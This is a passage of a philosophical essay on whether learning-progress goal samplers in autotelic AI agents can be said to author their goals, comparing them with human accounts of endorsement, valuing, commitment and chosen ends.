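Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, an anthology he edited, argues that a second-order desire is only another desire, and that being second-order gives it no special authority. If a man wants his ambition to move him, we can ask why this want represents him any better than the ambition does. Citing a third-order desire raises the same question. Watson's answer is that the man has to *identify* with the higher desire, but the higher desires were supposed to explain identification.

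The other problem is where the endorsement comes from. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions its citizens from birth to want the lives it has assigned to them. They might well want those desires to move them, and also act on them. The citizens would then meet Frankfurt's conditions, but the state seems to have a better claim than they do to have authored their goals.

### Judging what is worthwhile

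Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, had already proposed a different standard, based on the distinction between wanting and valuing. To value something is to think it good or worthwhile. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but he sees no value in doing so, not even a small amount that other considerations outweigh.

"What I most want" can therefore mean either what I desire most strongly or what I value most. Watson explains the difference using decision theory, which assigns each possible outcome an initial value and multiplies it by the outcome's probability to find the best action. He associates David Hume with the view that reason only does this arithmetic, and Plato with the view that reason also judges what has value and how much. The initial values play much the same role as the goal weights in a curriculum, since both must be set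 before anyone can calculate what to do.

Watson thinks that whether a desire expresses a person's values depends on its source, not on what it is a desire for. A person may want to eat because she is hungry, because eating is pleasant or because she thinks she should be well nourished. Valuing is not independent of appetite, however. People value a good meal partly because they get hungry, and would not value it otherwise.

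By this standard, an agent authors a goal if it pursues the goal because it judges the goal worth achieving. The best example is someone who has compared several causes, concluded that one matters most, and works for it for that reason. The squash player clearly does not meet this standard.

People with modest views of their own pursuits are harder to classify. A man may spend his evenings restoring old radios and admit that this is not particularly valuable, yet he does not disown the hobby as the addict disowns his craving. If we say that he values it more than he admits, almost any contented pursuit would count as valued, and the standard would rule out much less. Huxley's citizens are also a problem for the standard, because conditioning can shape judgements as easily as desires. Watson concedes in *Free Will* that the objection about indoctrination applies equally to his own account.

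### Commitment

A person can also judge an aim worthwhile and do nothing about it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a desire or a judgement because it shapes later planning. Once a pianist intends to give a recital in Leeds in June, she treats the matter as settled unless something important changes. She then has to work out what to play and how to get there, and she rules out conflicting plans. She can want to play in Leeds and to attend a wedding in Cork on the same day, but she cannot sensibly intend to do both.

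According to Bratman, intentions persist because people have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate what they do, with others and with their own later selves. This persistence is a much stronger commitment than the one in Colas and colleagues' definition of a goal.

The coin-tossing student is the best case for this standard. The toss gave her no reason to prefer the piano, but she then found a teacher, turned down a job that left no time to practise, and moved to a city with a conservatoire. By building other plans around the piano, she made it her aim in a way that the toss did not.

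Commitment to a goal does not by itself show whose goal it is, though. A lawyer may organise two years of her life around winning a case her firm assigned her. Her intention persists, leads to further plans and rules out conflicting ones. She may have authored the plans, but she did not select the case and may think the other side deserves to win.

### How ends can be chosen

Choosing a goal for a reason and judging its worth both raise an old difficulty. If we ask someone why she has a goal, she may cite a further goal, and we can ask why she has that one too. Eventually she reaches something she wants for its own sake. Bertrand Russell held that reason concerns means and "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". If he was right, nobody chooses their final ends for a reason.

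Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, tries to show that people can choose their ends. His example is Kate, who as a teenager has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a *maieutic* end, from the Greek word for midwifery. An agent achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends.

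Schmidtz argues that surgery need not be only a means for Kate, even if she takes it up in order to have a career, because her reason for *choosing* an end can differ from her reason for *pursuing* it. He might have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a university post, and still want to write after he retires. If Kate were pursuing surgery only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped caring about prestige. But she achieved the goal of settling on a career when she settled on surgery, so she has nothing left to do for that goal, and her pursuit of surgery does not depend on it.

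Schmidtz accepts that not every end can start this way. People find themselves wanting to survive and to be good at what they do, and these unchosen ends help them assess the ones they might adopt. He also accepts that choosing an end is often gradual. Nobody comes to love another person by a single act of will, and some people become absorbed in an end without deciding on it.

Schmidtz also asks whether any end must go unjustified. He suggests that people look for things to live for partly because having them strengthens the will to survive. Once they have found such things, survival is both an instinct and something they need for their other ends. This justification is circular, but he considers the circle harmless because each link is a claim about how people actually work. Those claims may not be true of everyone, and he presents the circle only as a possibility.

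For authorship, the distinction between choosing and pursuing is more useful than the circle. With it, we can credit Kate with choosing surgery even though she did not yet care about it for its own sake. But the maieutic end explains only why she adopted *some* career, since law would have achieved it equally well. To explain why she chose surgery over law, we need another reason, such as her wish to be good at her work and a belief about where her talents lie. If she had no such reason, she picked surgery rather than chose it.

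### Goals taken up for the sake of the struggle

Kate keeps the end she chose, but players of games often adopt an end for an hour and then drop it. In *Games* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes *achievement play*, playing because one cares about winning, from *striving play*, taking on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Striving play reverses the usual order, in which people adopt means because they want the end.

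A party game such as Twister shows how this works. The players put their hands and feet on coloured circles and try not to fall over. Falling over is the funniest part, but only if they were trying to stay up, so they have to care about staying up during the game and can forget it afterwards. A climber who could walk up the back of the cliff has a similar reason to take the hard route.

Striving play therefore separates pursuing a goal from valuing or inventing it, which the standards above tend to treat together. The player really pursues the goal, although she may think that achieving it has no value outside the game. She did not invent it, since the game's designer specified what counts as winning. But she can choose, for her own reasons, to play this game and so take up its goal for a while. Practice goals may be similar, because someone can try hard to achieve one without caring much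 a day later whether she did.

### The pianist and her app

Suppose a pianist uses an app that contains the 24 major and minor scales. The app records the fastest tempo at which she can play each scale without a mistake, and every morning it selects the scale whose tempo has risen most over the past week. Today it selects B-flat minor, which has risen from 80 to 92 beats per minute, and she practises it.

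She did not originate the aim of *playing the piano*, and at first her parents may have had more to do with it than she did. But at eighteen she turned down a place to study law because she cared more about music. She wants this aim to guide how she spends her days, thinks it worthwhile, and has arranged her working life around it. By every standard except origination, she is at least one of its authors. The app has no part in this aim. It would select the same scale from the same tempos even if she were practising only to please her father.

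The aim of *mastering B-flat minor* is less clear. If she already intended to master all 24 scales, this one is part of a larger aim that was hers before she bought the app. If she had never thought about it, the app drew her attention to it, although the app's makers had put it on the list. In that case, suppose she would need to reach 132 beats per minute to call the scale mastered, but her progress slows at 100 and the app moves on to another scale. If she carries on by herself until she reaches 132, she has committed herself to mastering it. If she stops when the app moves on, she probably never aimed to master it and only had a series of aims to practise it.

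The app does the most to determine the *decision to practise this scale today*. She has a reason to follow it, because it saves her from deliberating every morning and she believes its method works. But until the app selected B-flat minor, this reason did not favour that scale over the other 23. A coin could also have spared her the deliberation, but the app selects a scale because she is improving at it quickly, which she regards as a reason to practise it. She chose the method for a reason and accepts its basis for selecting B-flat minor, but she did not apply that basis herself.

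Whether she endorses today's selection depends partly on what she would do if it were a bad one. Suppose she has a recital tomorrow that includes a difficult run in E major. She may ignore the app and practise the run instead. The app has no information about the recital, so any judgement that E major matters more has to come from her. Her readiness to overrule the app is some evidence that she agrees with what it selects on ordinary days. If she would follow it even before the recital, there is no such evidence.

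She can also treat the number on the screen as the goal of a game, and try for 96 beats per minute because trying makes a dull exercise more absorbing. She would then seriously pursue 96 for twenty minutes, although nothing in her musical life depends on it.

### What writers on artificial agents require

Writers on artificial agents usually discuss these issues in terms of autonomy. In *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Yamada (2025) distinguishes *weak autonomy*, in which an agent selects its own actions under goals that come from outside, from *strong autonomy*, in which it also sets its own goals and values and can revise them. In Yamada's scheme, a weakly autonomous agent needs a function that combines perception and memory to select suitable actions, and a strongly autonomous agent also needs one that can rebuild its own evaluation criteria.

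An agent that selects its own goals by a fixed criterion falls between these definitions, because it sets goals but not values. In a footnote to *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) discusses a model in which the agent maintains its own agenda of goals, but its designers supplied the preference ordering that determines which goals go on it. He regards these goals as subordinate because the fixed ordering ultimately determines them. He reserves *full autonomy* for agents that can decide for themselves what their final goal or principle of action will be, which is close to what Immanuel Kant meant by giving oneself the law.

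Many writers on the long-term risks of AI have argued that no rational artificial agent could be autonomous in this sense. Such an agent would judge every action by its current final goal. Replacing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent would keep the goal it started with. Totschnig calls this the finality argument and gives two replies.

The first is that an agent's understanding of its goal depends on its understanding of the world. An agent told to make as many paper clips as possible might conclude that an object is no longer a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip. It would then act very differently from how its designers expected. Totschnig counts this kind of reinterpretation as full autonomy for all practical purposes. That seems too generous, because what an agent pursues can change in this way without the agent deciding anything.

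Totschnig also replies that an artificial agent with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, including that a goal is valid only if some value or principle supports it. He concludes that the agent would adopt the goals its values supported, and might give up the one it started with. This comes close to Watson's standard, since the agent would pursue goals because it judged them worthwhile. Totschnig considers the argument incontrovertible, but it depends on the agent being motivated by what it understands. An agent could understand that people justify their goals by their values without needing any such justification for its own.

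In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, Dennis (2020) questions whether full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. She imagines an agent that always aims at the good of humanity but takes up and drops many short-term goals as circumstances change. It might make paper clips until there are enough, then turn to something more useful. She does not find it obvious that such an agent is only weakly autonomous, and she thinks many people would call it fully autonomous. She also doubts the finality argument, partly because every agent's model of the world is imperfect, so an agent might change its final goal by mistake.

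The disagreement is mostly about how much a fixed criterion may leave open to interpretation. "The good of humanity" requires so much interpretation that an agent applying it has to work out much of what to aim at, whereas "the highest number" requires none. Dennis accepts that a definition of autonomy limited to goals as simple as maximising paper clips seems very weak. She also notes that most work on values in AI uses them to restrict how an agent pursues its goals, not to give it new ones.

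van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a lower bar. They argue that every autonomous system begins with goals from its designer or from nature, and that agents differ from other such systems because they develop *new* goals while pursuing those. A capuchin monkey that is looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then start trying to open any object it comes across, including kinds that it has never seen another monkey open. Some octopuses have found that they catch more prey when they hunt alongside certain fish, and may begin to look for those fish when they go hunting.

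On this account, a new goal is the agent's own because it results from what that individual has learned and done. The agent need not be conscious or have any view about whether the goal is worthwhile. The account improves on bare origination because it excludes the program that strings random notes together, since that program's goals do not depend on its experience. But it may still admit too much. A man who was bitten by a dog may try hard to avoid parks. That goal is new and results from his own history, but he may wish he did not have it.

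These standards all apply to whole agents, and a goal sampler is only one component of an agent, so the table restates each standard as a requirement on the sampler or on the agent that uses it.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Origination | The sampler produces goals that nobody supplied, and does not just draw from an existing set |
| Choice for a reason | A difference between the goals determines which one the sampler selects, and that difference is a reason for the agent |
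| Endorsement | The agent wants the selected goal, or the rule that selected it, to direct what it does |
| Judgement of worth | The selection depends on how worthwhile it would be to achieve each goal |
| Commitment | The selected goal persists, leads to further plans and rules out conflicting ones |
| Strong or full autonomy | The agent can revise the values or criteria by which it selects goals |
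| New goals from experience | Pursuing the goals it started with leads the agent to form others |

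## Is scheduling practice a way of authoring goals?

A learning-progress sampler decides what an agent practises next. There is a short argument that it nevertheless authors none of the agent's goals:

1. Authoring a goal requires originating it or settling, at least in part, that it is worth achieving.
2. A learning-progress sampler draws from a goal space that it did not make.
3. It ranks goals only by how much competence on them has changed.
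4. That ranking is indifferent to worth. If we exchange the worth of any two goals and leave their learning curves alone, the sampler behaves exactly as before.

If the sampler did not make the goal space, it seems not to have originated the goals, and it also seems not to have determined which of them are worth achieving if its ranking does not depend on how worthwhile they are. All four premises are open to question, and the last needs explaining first.

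### The exchange-of-worth test

Suppose a household robot is learning to fetch an inhaler and to stack coasters. Between two windows of practice, its success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.45 with the inhaler and from 0.30 to 0.50 with the coasters, so the ALP values are 0.05 and 0.20. If 20% of draws are random, as is usual, the sampler gives the inhaler 26% of the practice and the coasters 74%.

The robot's owner has asthma, so she gives the inhaler a weight of 10 and the coasters a weight of 1. Later she sells the robot to a man with healthy lungs who performs coaster tricks for a living, and he reverses the weights. The robot's learning curves don't change, so the shares of practice stay at 26% and 74%.

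We can call this the exchange-of-worth test. We can predict the result for SAGG-RIAC, CURIOUS, ALP-GMM and MAGELLAN without an experiment, because none of their sampling rules contains a goal weight. The condition about learning curves matters more for people than for the reaching arm, which computes its movements in the same way however much a point matters to anyone. People tend to try harder at what they care about, so a change in worth would often change how fast they improve.

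Multiplying each goal's progress by its weight, as Pappalardo and colleagues suggest, is an easy way to make a sampler respond to worth. The inhaler would then get 67% of the practice with the first owner and 12% with the second. But the owners supplied the weights, so the sampler would respond to what each goal is worth without determining it.

A single exchange can also mislead, as an example in *Deliberate Practice* (2026) shows. A robot can reach one outcome, worth 1, with a single skill, or another, worth 4, with two other skills in sequence. After one round of practice, the expected reward would be 0.2 for the single skill and 0.08 for the sequence. A method that looks one round ahead therefore keeps practising the single skill and ends with a reward of 1, although 20 rounds on the other two skills would have brought 4. If we exchange the values of the outcomes, the expected rewards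 become 0.8 and 0.02, and the method still practises the single skill, so the exchange doesn't reveal that the method uses worth in its calculations. The test shows indifference only if no exchange would change the behaviour, which is true of the four samplers.

The test shows that a sampler does not track the worth that goals already have, but selecting a goal might also give it worth. The student who tossed a coin between the piano and the cello had no difference in worth to track, and the piano came to matter to her because she took it up. The argument therefore also needs the premise that selection by a sampler does not make a goal matter more. This is true of the reaching arm, whose 100 test points count equally in the evaluation whether the sampler has drawn thousands of points near them or none.

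### Commitment for one episode

The first premise may be too strong. Once the sampler has drawn a point, that point directs the arm's movements, and Colas and colleagues require no further commitment for something to count as a goal. The sampler therefore helps make the point one of the agent's goals, which might count as a lesser kind of authorship.

Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, gives a reason to take such short commitments seriously. He calls the aims that players adopt *disposable ends*. In a board game that rewards collecting green tokens, the players have no interest in the tokens before they read the rules. They may work hard to collect them for an hour and then put them all away in a plastic bag.

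Nguyen argues that players have to treat winning as something very like a final end while they play. He describes a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept giving him money, just to bankrupt him again. The boy never put his enjoyment out of his mind, so he did not really pursue the win.

The reaching arm cannot make this mistake of falling short now to leave room for progress later, because its movement controller receives the sampled point but not the reason for sampling it. During each attempt, the controller is directed only at reaching that point.

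However, this lesser authorship has little to do with learning progress, since a sampler that draws points at random produces the same commitment. A pair of dice would too, so if starting an episode is enough for authorship, dice also author goals.

When we ask whose choice a commitment in a game was, we also look beyond the commitment itself. Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he thinks he could reasonably refuse, because the matches would become unequal. He tries to win during a match, but refusing the lessons would show that winning is not his ultimate aim. Camp, discussing his account, observes that people regularly take up hobbies such as knitting or kickboxing for health or company. In these cases the longer-lasting aim explains the choice. The only such aim we could plausibly attribute to a learning-progress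 sampler is learning.

A more demanding idea of commitment counts against the sampler. If the household robot's success with the inhaler sticks at 45%, the goal's ALP falls to zero and the sampler selects it only in random draws. Someone committed to fetching the inhaler reliably would treat the plateau as a reason to try another method. The sampler keeps favoring a goal as long as competence on it is changing, whether or not the agent has achieved it.

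### Goals that nobody has thought of

The arm's sampler did not make its goal space, but that space is very large. At a resolution of a thousandth of a unit, its 150-by-300-unit rectangle contains about 45 billion points. Baranes and Oudeyer set the limits of the rectangle and cannot have considered more than a few of the points in it. The same is true of the millions of possible goals in Little-Zoo. It seems odd to credit the experimenters with goals they never had in mind.

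van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, draw a distinction that supports this objection. They ask whether the constraints that designers build into a robot determine the content of its behaviour or only its form. An instruction to go to the red shelf determines the content. A heuristic such as "practise where competence is changing fastest" mentions no goal at all, so the robot's body, surroundings and history determine where it leads. According to van Lier and colleagues, sufficiently general heuristics give a robot "decisional" autonomy, beyond the merely behavioural kind.

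The designers do leave the particular goals open, but this does not show that the sampler authors them, because a goal may have no author. Neither a person nor the wheel decides where a roulette ball will land.

Learning progress also has little to do with which particular goal comes up. SAGG-RIAC, CURIOUS and ALP-GMM mostly use it to select a region, module or cloud of goals, which the agent never tries to achieve as a group, and then draw one goal from it at random. The exact goal, which is the part nobody had thought of, therefore comes from the random draw.

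MAGELLAN, by contrast, scores every goal separately, so progress affects each goal's chance of being chosen. But the experimenters assembled those goals before training began. In the four systems, then, learning progress either selects a goal from an existing list or does not single out any particular goal.

The premise about the goal space is false for some other agents. According to *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), autotelic agents that discover new goals generally do so by sampling from goals they have already achieved. By selecting what such an agent practises, the sampler can indirectly influence which goals the agent has available later, although another component turns outcomes into goals.

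Researchers often describe selecting a goal as setting one, even when the goal isn't new. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) acknowledges that most autotelic agents come with one or several goal spaces, but denies that agents which follow instructions are truly autotelic, because they do not set their own goals. The difference can be very small. The agent in Little-Zoo is following an instruction if a person types "grow lion", but setting its own goal if MAGELLAN draws the same words from its list. The agent doesn't invent the goal in either case, so any authorship has to lie in the selection.

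### Learning as a final end

The selection would look more like a choice if the agent wanted learning for its own sake, as a final end. It would then have a reason to prefer goals on which it makes more progress, so it would be choosing them and not just picking. Some people are like this. A retired engineer may work on whichever branch of mathematics she is improving at fastest, and care about the theorems only for what they teach her.

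The engineer's case also limits the exchange-of-worth test, which exchanges the worth of *achieving* two goals. For her, the worth lies in *pursuing* them and depends on how much she learns, so we cannot exchange it without changing her learning curves. Anyone who thinks that determining what is worth pursuing can amount to authorship will therefore reject the first premise as it stands.

The goals would not then have to be only means to learning, though one reply is that they would be. Schmidtz distinguishes means from *constitutive* ends. If he wants some exercise, a two-mile run is a form of exercise, not a step on the way to it. In the same way, practising a reach could be a form of learning.

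Schmidtz adds that we often need further criteria to choose between such options. For example, an exercise bike may be easier on the knees than a run but too noisy for the neighbours early in the morning. If no criterion favours either option, we can only pick one. Learning progress can serve as such a criterion. If learning is the agent's end, SAGG-RIAC chooses among regions but only picks among the points in the selected region.

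A better reply is that the designers set the agent's ultimate goal. van Lier and colleagues describe open-ended learning robots as having the assigned "meta-task of learning as much as possible". Colas and colleagues describe even learning progress as a means, which designers use to organise practice so that performance improves over the long term.

But an end can be someone's own even if they did not choose it, as with the wish to be competent that Schmidtz describes. So showing that the end came from someone else is not enough to support the reply.

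It is more doubtful whether these agents have learning as an end at all. In most of them, only the sampler uses learning progress to decide anything. Training rewards the policy for achieving the current goal, not for learning from it. If an engineer replaced the sampler with random draws and the agent learned more slowly, the rest of the agent would work as before, and no part of it would act to restore the faster learning. By contrast, a person who loves learning and has to do dull exercises may look for ways to make them more instructive.

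The goals also never come to matter for their own sake. Schmidtz compares the ends we start with to a launching pad, which serves its purpose by being left behind. His surgeon, Kate, came to care about surgery itself. If she had followed learning progress, she would have left surgery when her skills levelled off and perhaps enrolled in law school. Any goal can give way to another that offers more progress. Learning itself could still be a final end, since the retired engineer may also drop a topic once she has mastered it.

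An agent that decides which goals are worth pursuing should also be able to decide that none of the available ones are. The samplers described here always return a goal, since they can draw at random even when progress is zero everywhere. The island agents in *Is this machine playing?*, which had no sampler, sometimes stopped. After building a monument shaped like a spiral galaxy, one agent wrote that it was resting on the edge of its galaxy. When automatic prompts told it to continue, it replied several times with just a full stop. We cannot tell whether this reflected a judgement or a habit from training, but the agent did have the option of doing nothing.

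### The objection from human development

If a sampler authors no goals because it does not judge their worth, the same argument may seem to show that people author none. People did not choose how evolution built them, and in experiments learning progress helps to predict which activities they turn to. Colas and colleagues note that human skill discovery does not aim at any specific future task and emerged from a process that maximised reproductive success. Schmidtz cites a psychological account on which exploration and play in children and young animals serve to develop competence. A baby who keeps batting at a mobile has presumably not judged that moving it is worthwhile, so she seems to author no goals either. It then becomes hard to explain how she can author them as an adult.

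However, none of the four premises is about evolution or design. The argument would apply to people in general only if they chose what to practise without regard to its worth, as the sampler does. If players in the monster game were told that one family was real and that a neighbour would use what they learned to feed a sick animal, we would expect many of them to spend more time on that family, even if they were improving faster at another. This prediction is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

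The samplers have no input for this information. A person may follow learning progress much of the time and still pass the exchange-of-worth test, because other things guide her too.

The baby is a harder case. The argument implies that she authors her goals only in the lesser sense, if at all. This seems acceptable, because we can say that she is trying to reach the mobile without implying that she has made this her aim in the way her older sister has made swimming for the county hers.

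Children don't begin to author goals at any clear moment, and they develop the necessary abilities partly through practice that they never judged worthwhile. Following learning progress could therefore help a child become able to author goals, even if it isn't itself a way of authoring them. The same could be true of an artificial agent, if it had other abilities that this practice could develop.

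The objection is stronger against the reply that the designers fixed learning as the end. If people can make the ends evolution gave them their own, we need a reason to think that an agent could never do the same with an end an engineer gave it. The fact that engineers have purposes and evolution has none does not seem to be such a reason. Suppose a blind search through millions of programs produced an exact copy of CURIOUS. The copy would select the same modules as the original under the same conditions, so it would be strange to call the copy an author but not the original.

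*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead defines an agent as autonomous if nobody retains authority over its pursuit of its goals, wherever those goals came from. Evolution cannot revoke a person's aims, whereas Gaven and colleagues could and did replace every goal their agent trained on. This difference between people and laboratory agents is real, but it concerns who controls them, not who authored their goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* explicitly allows for an autonomous agent whose owner authored its goals at creation. If the experimenters permanently gave up control of the reaching arm, the arm could become autonomous in this sense without any change to its sampler.

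### Inside or outside the learner

Portelas and colleagues present ALP-GMM, a teacher that selects tasks for a student, as a solution to the strategic student problem, in which the student selects its own tasks. They can use either description because the calculation is the same whether the teacher or the student does the selecting.

For other researchers, whether an agent is autotelic depends on whether goal generation happens inside it. Colas and colleagues note that systems with external goals can often become autotelic if designers integrate goal generation into the agent. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* defines an agent as autotelic if its goal generation process is fully internal to it.

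Suppose we move ALP-GMM from a separate computer to one inside the walker. Given the same random numbers and the same results from the student, it sets the same tracks in the same order, and swapping the worth of two tracks still has no effect. The move may change whose selection it is, because once the sampler counts as part of the walker, we can say that the walker selects its own tasks. But if the selection was not authorship before the move, the move can't make it authorship.

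Basing the selection on the learner's own model might also make it the learner's own. MAGELLAN's predictor starts from the same language model as the policy. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023), a study of text-based agents, tests a "metacognitive" configuration in which the agent uses knowledge of its own competence to target goals of intermediate difficulty. In both cases, what the agent practises depends on facts about it.

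However, whether a choice is someone's own does not depend on how accurately it reflects the facts about her. If a physiotherapist measures every joint in a patient's body and then chooses her exercises, the choice is still the physiotherapist's. A teenager who badly overestimates his singing and enters a competition has still made his own choice.

*A Song of Ice and Fire* also reports that random goals are a very good baseline for exploration, and that even unfeasible goals can be useful if they lead to diverse behaviour. Such goals help the agent whether or not anyone thinks they are worth achieving.

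It matters more whether the learner's other concerns can influence the sampler. The pianist can ignore her app before a recital. If a surgeon implanted the app in her head and she could no longer ignore it, its selections would come from inside her but would be less her own. Neither the walker nor the reaching arm can reject the track or point its sampler selects.

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* calls an agent *teachable* if other agents can influence its internal goal generation. To judge whether an agent authors its goals, we would also want to know whether the rest of the agent can influence its goal generation, which the definitions of "autotelic" and "teachable" don't specify.

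### Selecting problems and formulating them

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) defends a current version of the view that selecting is less than formulating a problem. "Sampling" here means the way a language model generates text, by repeatedly drawing the next piece from a probability distribution, and not goal sampling. The paper claims that current agents built on language models explore by varying what they draw, without improving a model of their surroundings.

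They would call an agent "curious" only if it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions during the current interaction, chooses actions partly for the improvement it expects, and retains what it has learned once the interaction ends. They accept learning progress as one measure of the expected improvement, so their criticism of random exploration does not apply directly to the samplers discussed here.

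They also suggest a test of whether an agent acts in order to learn. Among actions of similar value for its task, the agent should prefer the more informative one, and it should lose this preference when researchers remove the internal signal. A learning-progress sampler passes a version of this test for goals, since it prefers goals with more progress and loses the preference if we remove the progress term.

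A fifth condition, which applies only to open-ended curiosity, is that the agent must originate what it investigates, including what counts as worth understanding. It might propose its own benchmark, measure of success or field of problems. Amayuelas and colleagues find no system that fully meets this condition, though they think work on autotelic agents explores parts of the problem. They credit existing research agents with a "genuine inquiry direction at the sub-goal level", for example when an agent decides which candidate solution to inspect. But the agent makes these choices within a fixed frame that people supply. AutoDiscovery comes closest to meeting the condition because it chooses questions without a specified research goal, but only about datasets that people have provided.

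This condition concerns what an agent tries to understand, so it needs some adapting before it applies to goals such as reaching a point. Once it is adapted, a learning-progress sampler deserves similar credit to the research agents. The sampler directs practice in a way that nobody specified in detail, but it does not propose a new test of success or a new kind of goal.

The fifth condition is stricter than the first premise of the argument against authorship. A doctoral student who takes on her supervisor's question because she thinks it important satisfies the premise, since she has decided for herself that the question is worth answering. She does not meet the fifth condition, because she did not originate the question. A sampler should therefore not be denied authorship just because it does not formulate problems, since many people who author goals don't either. The sampler's difficulty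 is that, unlike the student, it does not decide for itself that its goals are worth pursuing.

### The answer under each standard

The table applies the standards of authorship to a learning-progress sampler and the agent that uses it.

| Standard | Does the sampler author goals? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Origination | No | The goal space is given, and any novelty in the exact goal comes from random numbers |
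| Choice for a reason | Only if learning is an end of the agent | Progress is then a reason to prefer some goals or groups of goals to others |
| Endorsement | No | No part of the agent wants the goal, or the rule that selected it, to direct what it does |
| Judgement of worth | No | Exchanging the worth of two goals changes nothing |
| Commitment | For one episode at most | The policy pursues the goal until the episode ends, but would do the same with a random one |
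| Strong or full autonomy | No | The sampler cannot revise the rule by which it selects |
| New goals from experience | Not by itself | Experience affects which goals it selects, but another component has to form new ones |

Endorsement is the standard that depends most on who is using the sampler. The pianist can look at the scale her app has selected and want it to guide her morning, but the walker has no comparable attitude to its track. The same algorithm can therefore contribute to a goal that someone endorses or to one that nobody does, depending on the setting.

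Yamada treats autonomy as a spectrum, from acting towards external goals to generating and revising goals. A learning-progress sampler moves an agent slightly beyond the lower end, because nobody has to tell the agent which goal to pursue next. But the agent cannot decide that progress is a poor guide and select goals by another criterion. Designers revised the criterion for the agent when they replaced signed progress with absolute progress.

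Whether scheduling practice counts as authoring goals remains open only if authoring means choosing for a reason, and evidence about the particular agent could help settle it. If an agent gave up some reward to keep learning, looked for instructive ways to do dull tasks, and resisted changes that slowed its learning, we would have grounds to say that learning was one of its ends. The experiments with SAGG-RIAC, CURIOUS, ALP-GMM and MAGELLAN tested for none of these behaviors. They measured how well the agents performed, and an agent can perform well under a progress-based schedule whether or not learning is one of its ends.

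## Does the order of practice shape which goals the agent can later pursue?

The strongest case for calling the sampler a partial author is that its selections have lasting effects, which the argument against authorship omits because it covers only one selection at a time. What an agent practises early affects what it can do later, and some goals stay out of reach until it has the right skills. If the order of practice helps determine which goals the agent can reach, the sampler might be partly responsible for those goals, even though it never assessed their worth.

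### Two skills and twenty sessions

Suppose an agent can practise two skills, A and B. Each takes 15 sessions to master, and the success rate after *n* sessions is

success = (*n* ÷ 15)²

Progress starts slowly and speeds up. The first session raises the success rate by less than 0.005, and the fifteenth raises it by 0.13. The sampler picks the first skill at random, stays with whichever skill last improved, and switches to the other when progress stops.

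| Total sessions | If the first session is on A | If the first session is on B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A 0.44, B 0 | A 0, B 0.44 |
| 20 | A 1, B 0.11 | A 0.11, B 1 |
| 30 | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |

Two agents that began as exact copies have different abilities after 20 sessions because of one chance draw. By the end of 30 sessions, both have mastered everything, and the order of practice no longer makes any difference to their abilities.

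The example can be extended with two more goals, C and D. The agent can start on C only after mastering A, and on D only after mastering B. After 20 sessions, one agent can start on C and the other on D. An agent that alternated between A and B would have a success rate of 0.44 on each and could start on neither C nor D. An agent that chose at random before every session would master A or B in only about 4% of runs. The sampler's rule therefore explains why each agent can start on a further goal, but which goal that is depends on chance.

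New goals also make the effect last longer. If C and D take 15 sessions each, each agent needs 60 sessions to master all four, and the order can matter until then. If every mastered skill opened another goal, the two agents might never end up with the same abilities.

Whether the order of practice matters depends on how much of the goal space the agent can master in the time available. In Little-Zoo, the agent trained with MAGELLAN eventually mastered nearly every goal. The walkers trained with ALP-GMM mastered fewer than half of the Stump Tracks, so their early practice could have affected their final abilities.

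*From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) gives a classic example of such path dependence, the "hot stove effect", in which a learner neglects an option after one bad outcome. In the two-skill case, the agent neglects B because it happened to start with A. Most real samplers reduce this effect by drawing some goals at random.

*What do we learn about development from baby robots?* (2015) reports that a curiosity-driven robot often went through the same broad stages when researchers repeated an experiment with the same settings. But *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that individual runs can reverse the order of stages or produce different kinds of behaviour. One reason is that the same motor command doesn't always have the same result. In CURIOUS, too, a few lucky successes could determine whether the agent learned Stack or Pick and Place first.

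### Tools as stepping stones

Forestier and colleagues studied tasks in which an agent has to use one object to move another. They built three settings:

- A simulated arm can pick up a magnetic stick and use it to move a magnetic toy that is otherwise out of reach.
- A Minecraft character can find a pickaxe, use it to break diamond blocks, and then push a cart that stands behind them.
- A real humanoid robot can move two joysticks. The right one controls a small toy robot that can push a ball, and the left one controls nothing.

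Each object has its own goal space of positions or paths. The main sampler usually chooses an object by learning progress and then draws a random goal for it.

The researchers measured how often practice with one object led the agent to move another. With the simulated arm, practising hand movements moved the stick in about 1.5% of attempts but almost never moved the toy. Practising with the stick moved the toy in about 0.1% of attempts. In Minecraft, an agent that acted at random never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes. Practising movement led the agent to the pickaxe in about 10% of episodes, practising with the pickaxe broke blocks in about 1%, and practising on the blocks moved the cart in about 8%.

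To test the effect of the schedule, the researchers compared the progress-based sampler with three alternatives. One always practised with a single advanced object (the toy, the cart or the ball), one chose objects at random, and one followed a hand-designed order from easy objects to hard ones. The table gives median results. The percentages are shares of the positions in each goal space that the agent reached, and the cart row counts distinct outcomes.

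| Object | One advanced object only | Random object | Learning progress | Hand-made order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stick | 0% | 36% | 61% | 67% |
| Magnetic toy | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Pickaxe | 7% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Cart | 0 | 162 | 360 | 787 |
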